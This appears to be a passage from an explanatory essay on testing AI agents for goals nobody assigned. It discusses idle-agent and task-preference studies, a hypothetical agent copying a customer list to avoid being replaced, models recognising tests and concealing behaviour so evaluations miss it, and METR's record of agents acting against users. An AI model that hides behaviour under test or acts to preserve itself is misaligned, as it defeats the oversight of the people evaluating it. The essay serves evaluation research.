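Another way to find candidate goals is to give an agent nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and a way to message an operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model did three runs of ten cycles and kept its notes from one cycle to the next. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

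GPT-5 and o3 carried out projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run. If every run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, at the overall rates, at least three of the six models would have stuck to one pattern in every run only about 3% of the time, so the models probably have different tendencies. But each model's runs began with the same instructions and used settings that allowed little randomness, so their agreement doesn't show that the agents were pursuing a goal. Szeider thought the patterns probably came from training data and the models' design, and proposed using them as a baseline for what agents do when a task is unclear.

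Researchers can also let a model choose between tasks. Anthropic repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4 two tasks and asked it to do whichever it preferred. Some tasks amounted to doing nothing, as a baseline. The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. It also tended to prefer tasks that let it do as it liked over tasks with specific instructions. Choices like these can suggest what to test next, but preferring one option to another doesn't show that the model would work to bring about either one.

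### Goals that the test would miss

Different goals often require the same first steps. An agent will need access to the database whether its goal is to finish a refund, save the company money or keep the customer list for itself. Frequent requests for access therefore reveal little about its goal. The researcher may also miss an unassigned goal by attributing most of the requests to the assigned tasks.

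A high baseline also makes an increase harder to detect. If the tasks alone lead the agent to request access in 60% of runs, detecting a rise to 70% takes about 142 runs, compared with 43 for a rise from 5% to 15%.

Some goals may affect behaviour only in rare situations. Suppose the agent copies the customer list only when it learns that the company plans to replace it, which happens in one run in 1,000. In 130 runs, there is an 88% chance that this never happens. The researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Creating the situation on purpose would be much quicker, but the researcher would have to think of it first.

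The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed awareness of being evaluated, or reasoned about being graded, at significant rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. These findings show that models can recognise tests, but not that they hide a goal when they do.

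However, even occasional concealment would weaken the test considerably. Suppose the agent would normally copy the list in 15% of runs, but recognises half of all runs as tests and never copies the list in those. The observed rate falls to 7.5%, and the chance that 43 runs will reveal the increase falls from 80% to about 23%. If the agent recognised every run as a test, no number of runs would reveal the increase.

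Records of ordinary use reduce this problem, because they contain no artificial test for the system to recognise. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model for signs of distress or happiness, and found distress in 0.55% of them and extreme happiness in 0.71%. Researchers could search similar records for outcomes that nobody requested. But a researcher who only reads records can't delete the copy of the customer list and see what the agent does next.

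### Using the test as one signal among several

Such tests still seem worth running despite these problems. Researchers can run them without the agent's own account of its goals or access to the model's internal numbers, and can repeat them on each new version of a model. Repeated testing showed Anthropic that bliss, as the company defined it, had disappeared and other endings had replaced it.

The tests also measure how often a behavior occurs, which incident reports don't. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR can describe how far each agent went and what it concealed, but the list doesn't include the number of similar runs that had no incident.

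A false alarm can also be useful. An agent that leaves copies of the customer list everywhere out of habit has no hidden goal, but the company still has a privacy problem. Once the researcher finds the habit, the company can fix it without first working out what caused it.

The case against using the test this way is that its results are easy to overinterpret. If goals that nobody assigned are rare, shared habits will cause many more alarms than goals do. A result with no alarms may be worse, because people may read it as evidence that the agent has no goals of its own, when it covers only the listed outcomes and tested situations. Developers might also train a model until it stops raising alarms. This could teach it to avoid the outcome only in situations that resemble the test, which would make later tests of the same kind uninformative.

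Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the outcomes on a list reflect a real goal, and that the test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. A flagged outcome then has about a 4% chance of reflecting a goal. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 14%, and if a third such method does too, to 39%. An outcome that the first test doesn't flag has about a 0.25% chance of reflecting a goal, down from 1%.

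The other methods might include examining the model's internal activity, searching records of ordinary use, and changing what the outcome leads to. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since a strong habit that produces a false result in one could do the same in the others. Agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons is therefore stronger evidence than another hundred runs of the same test.
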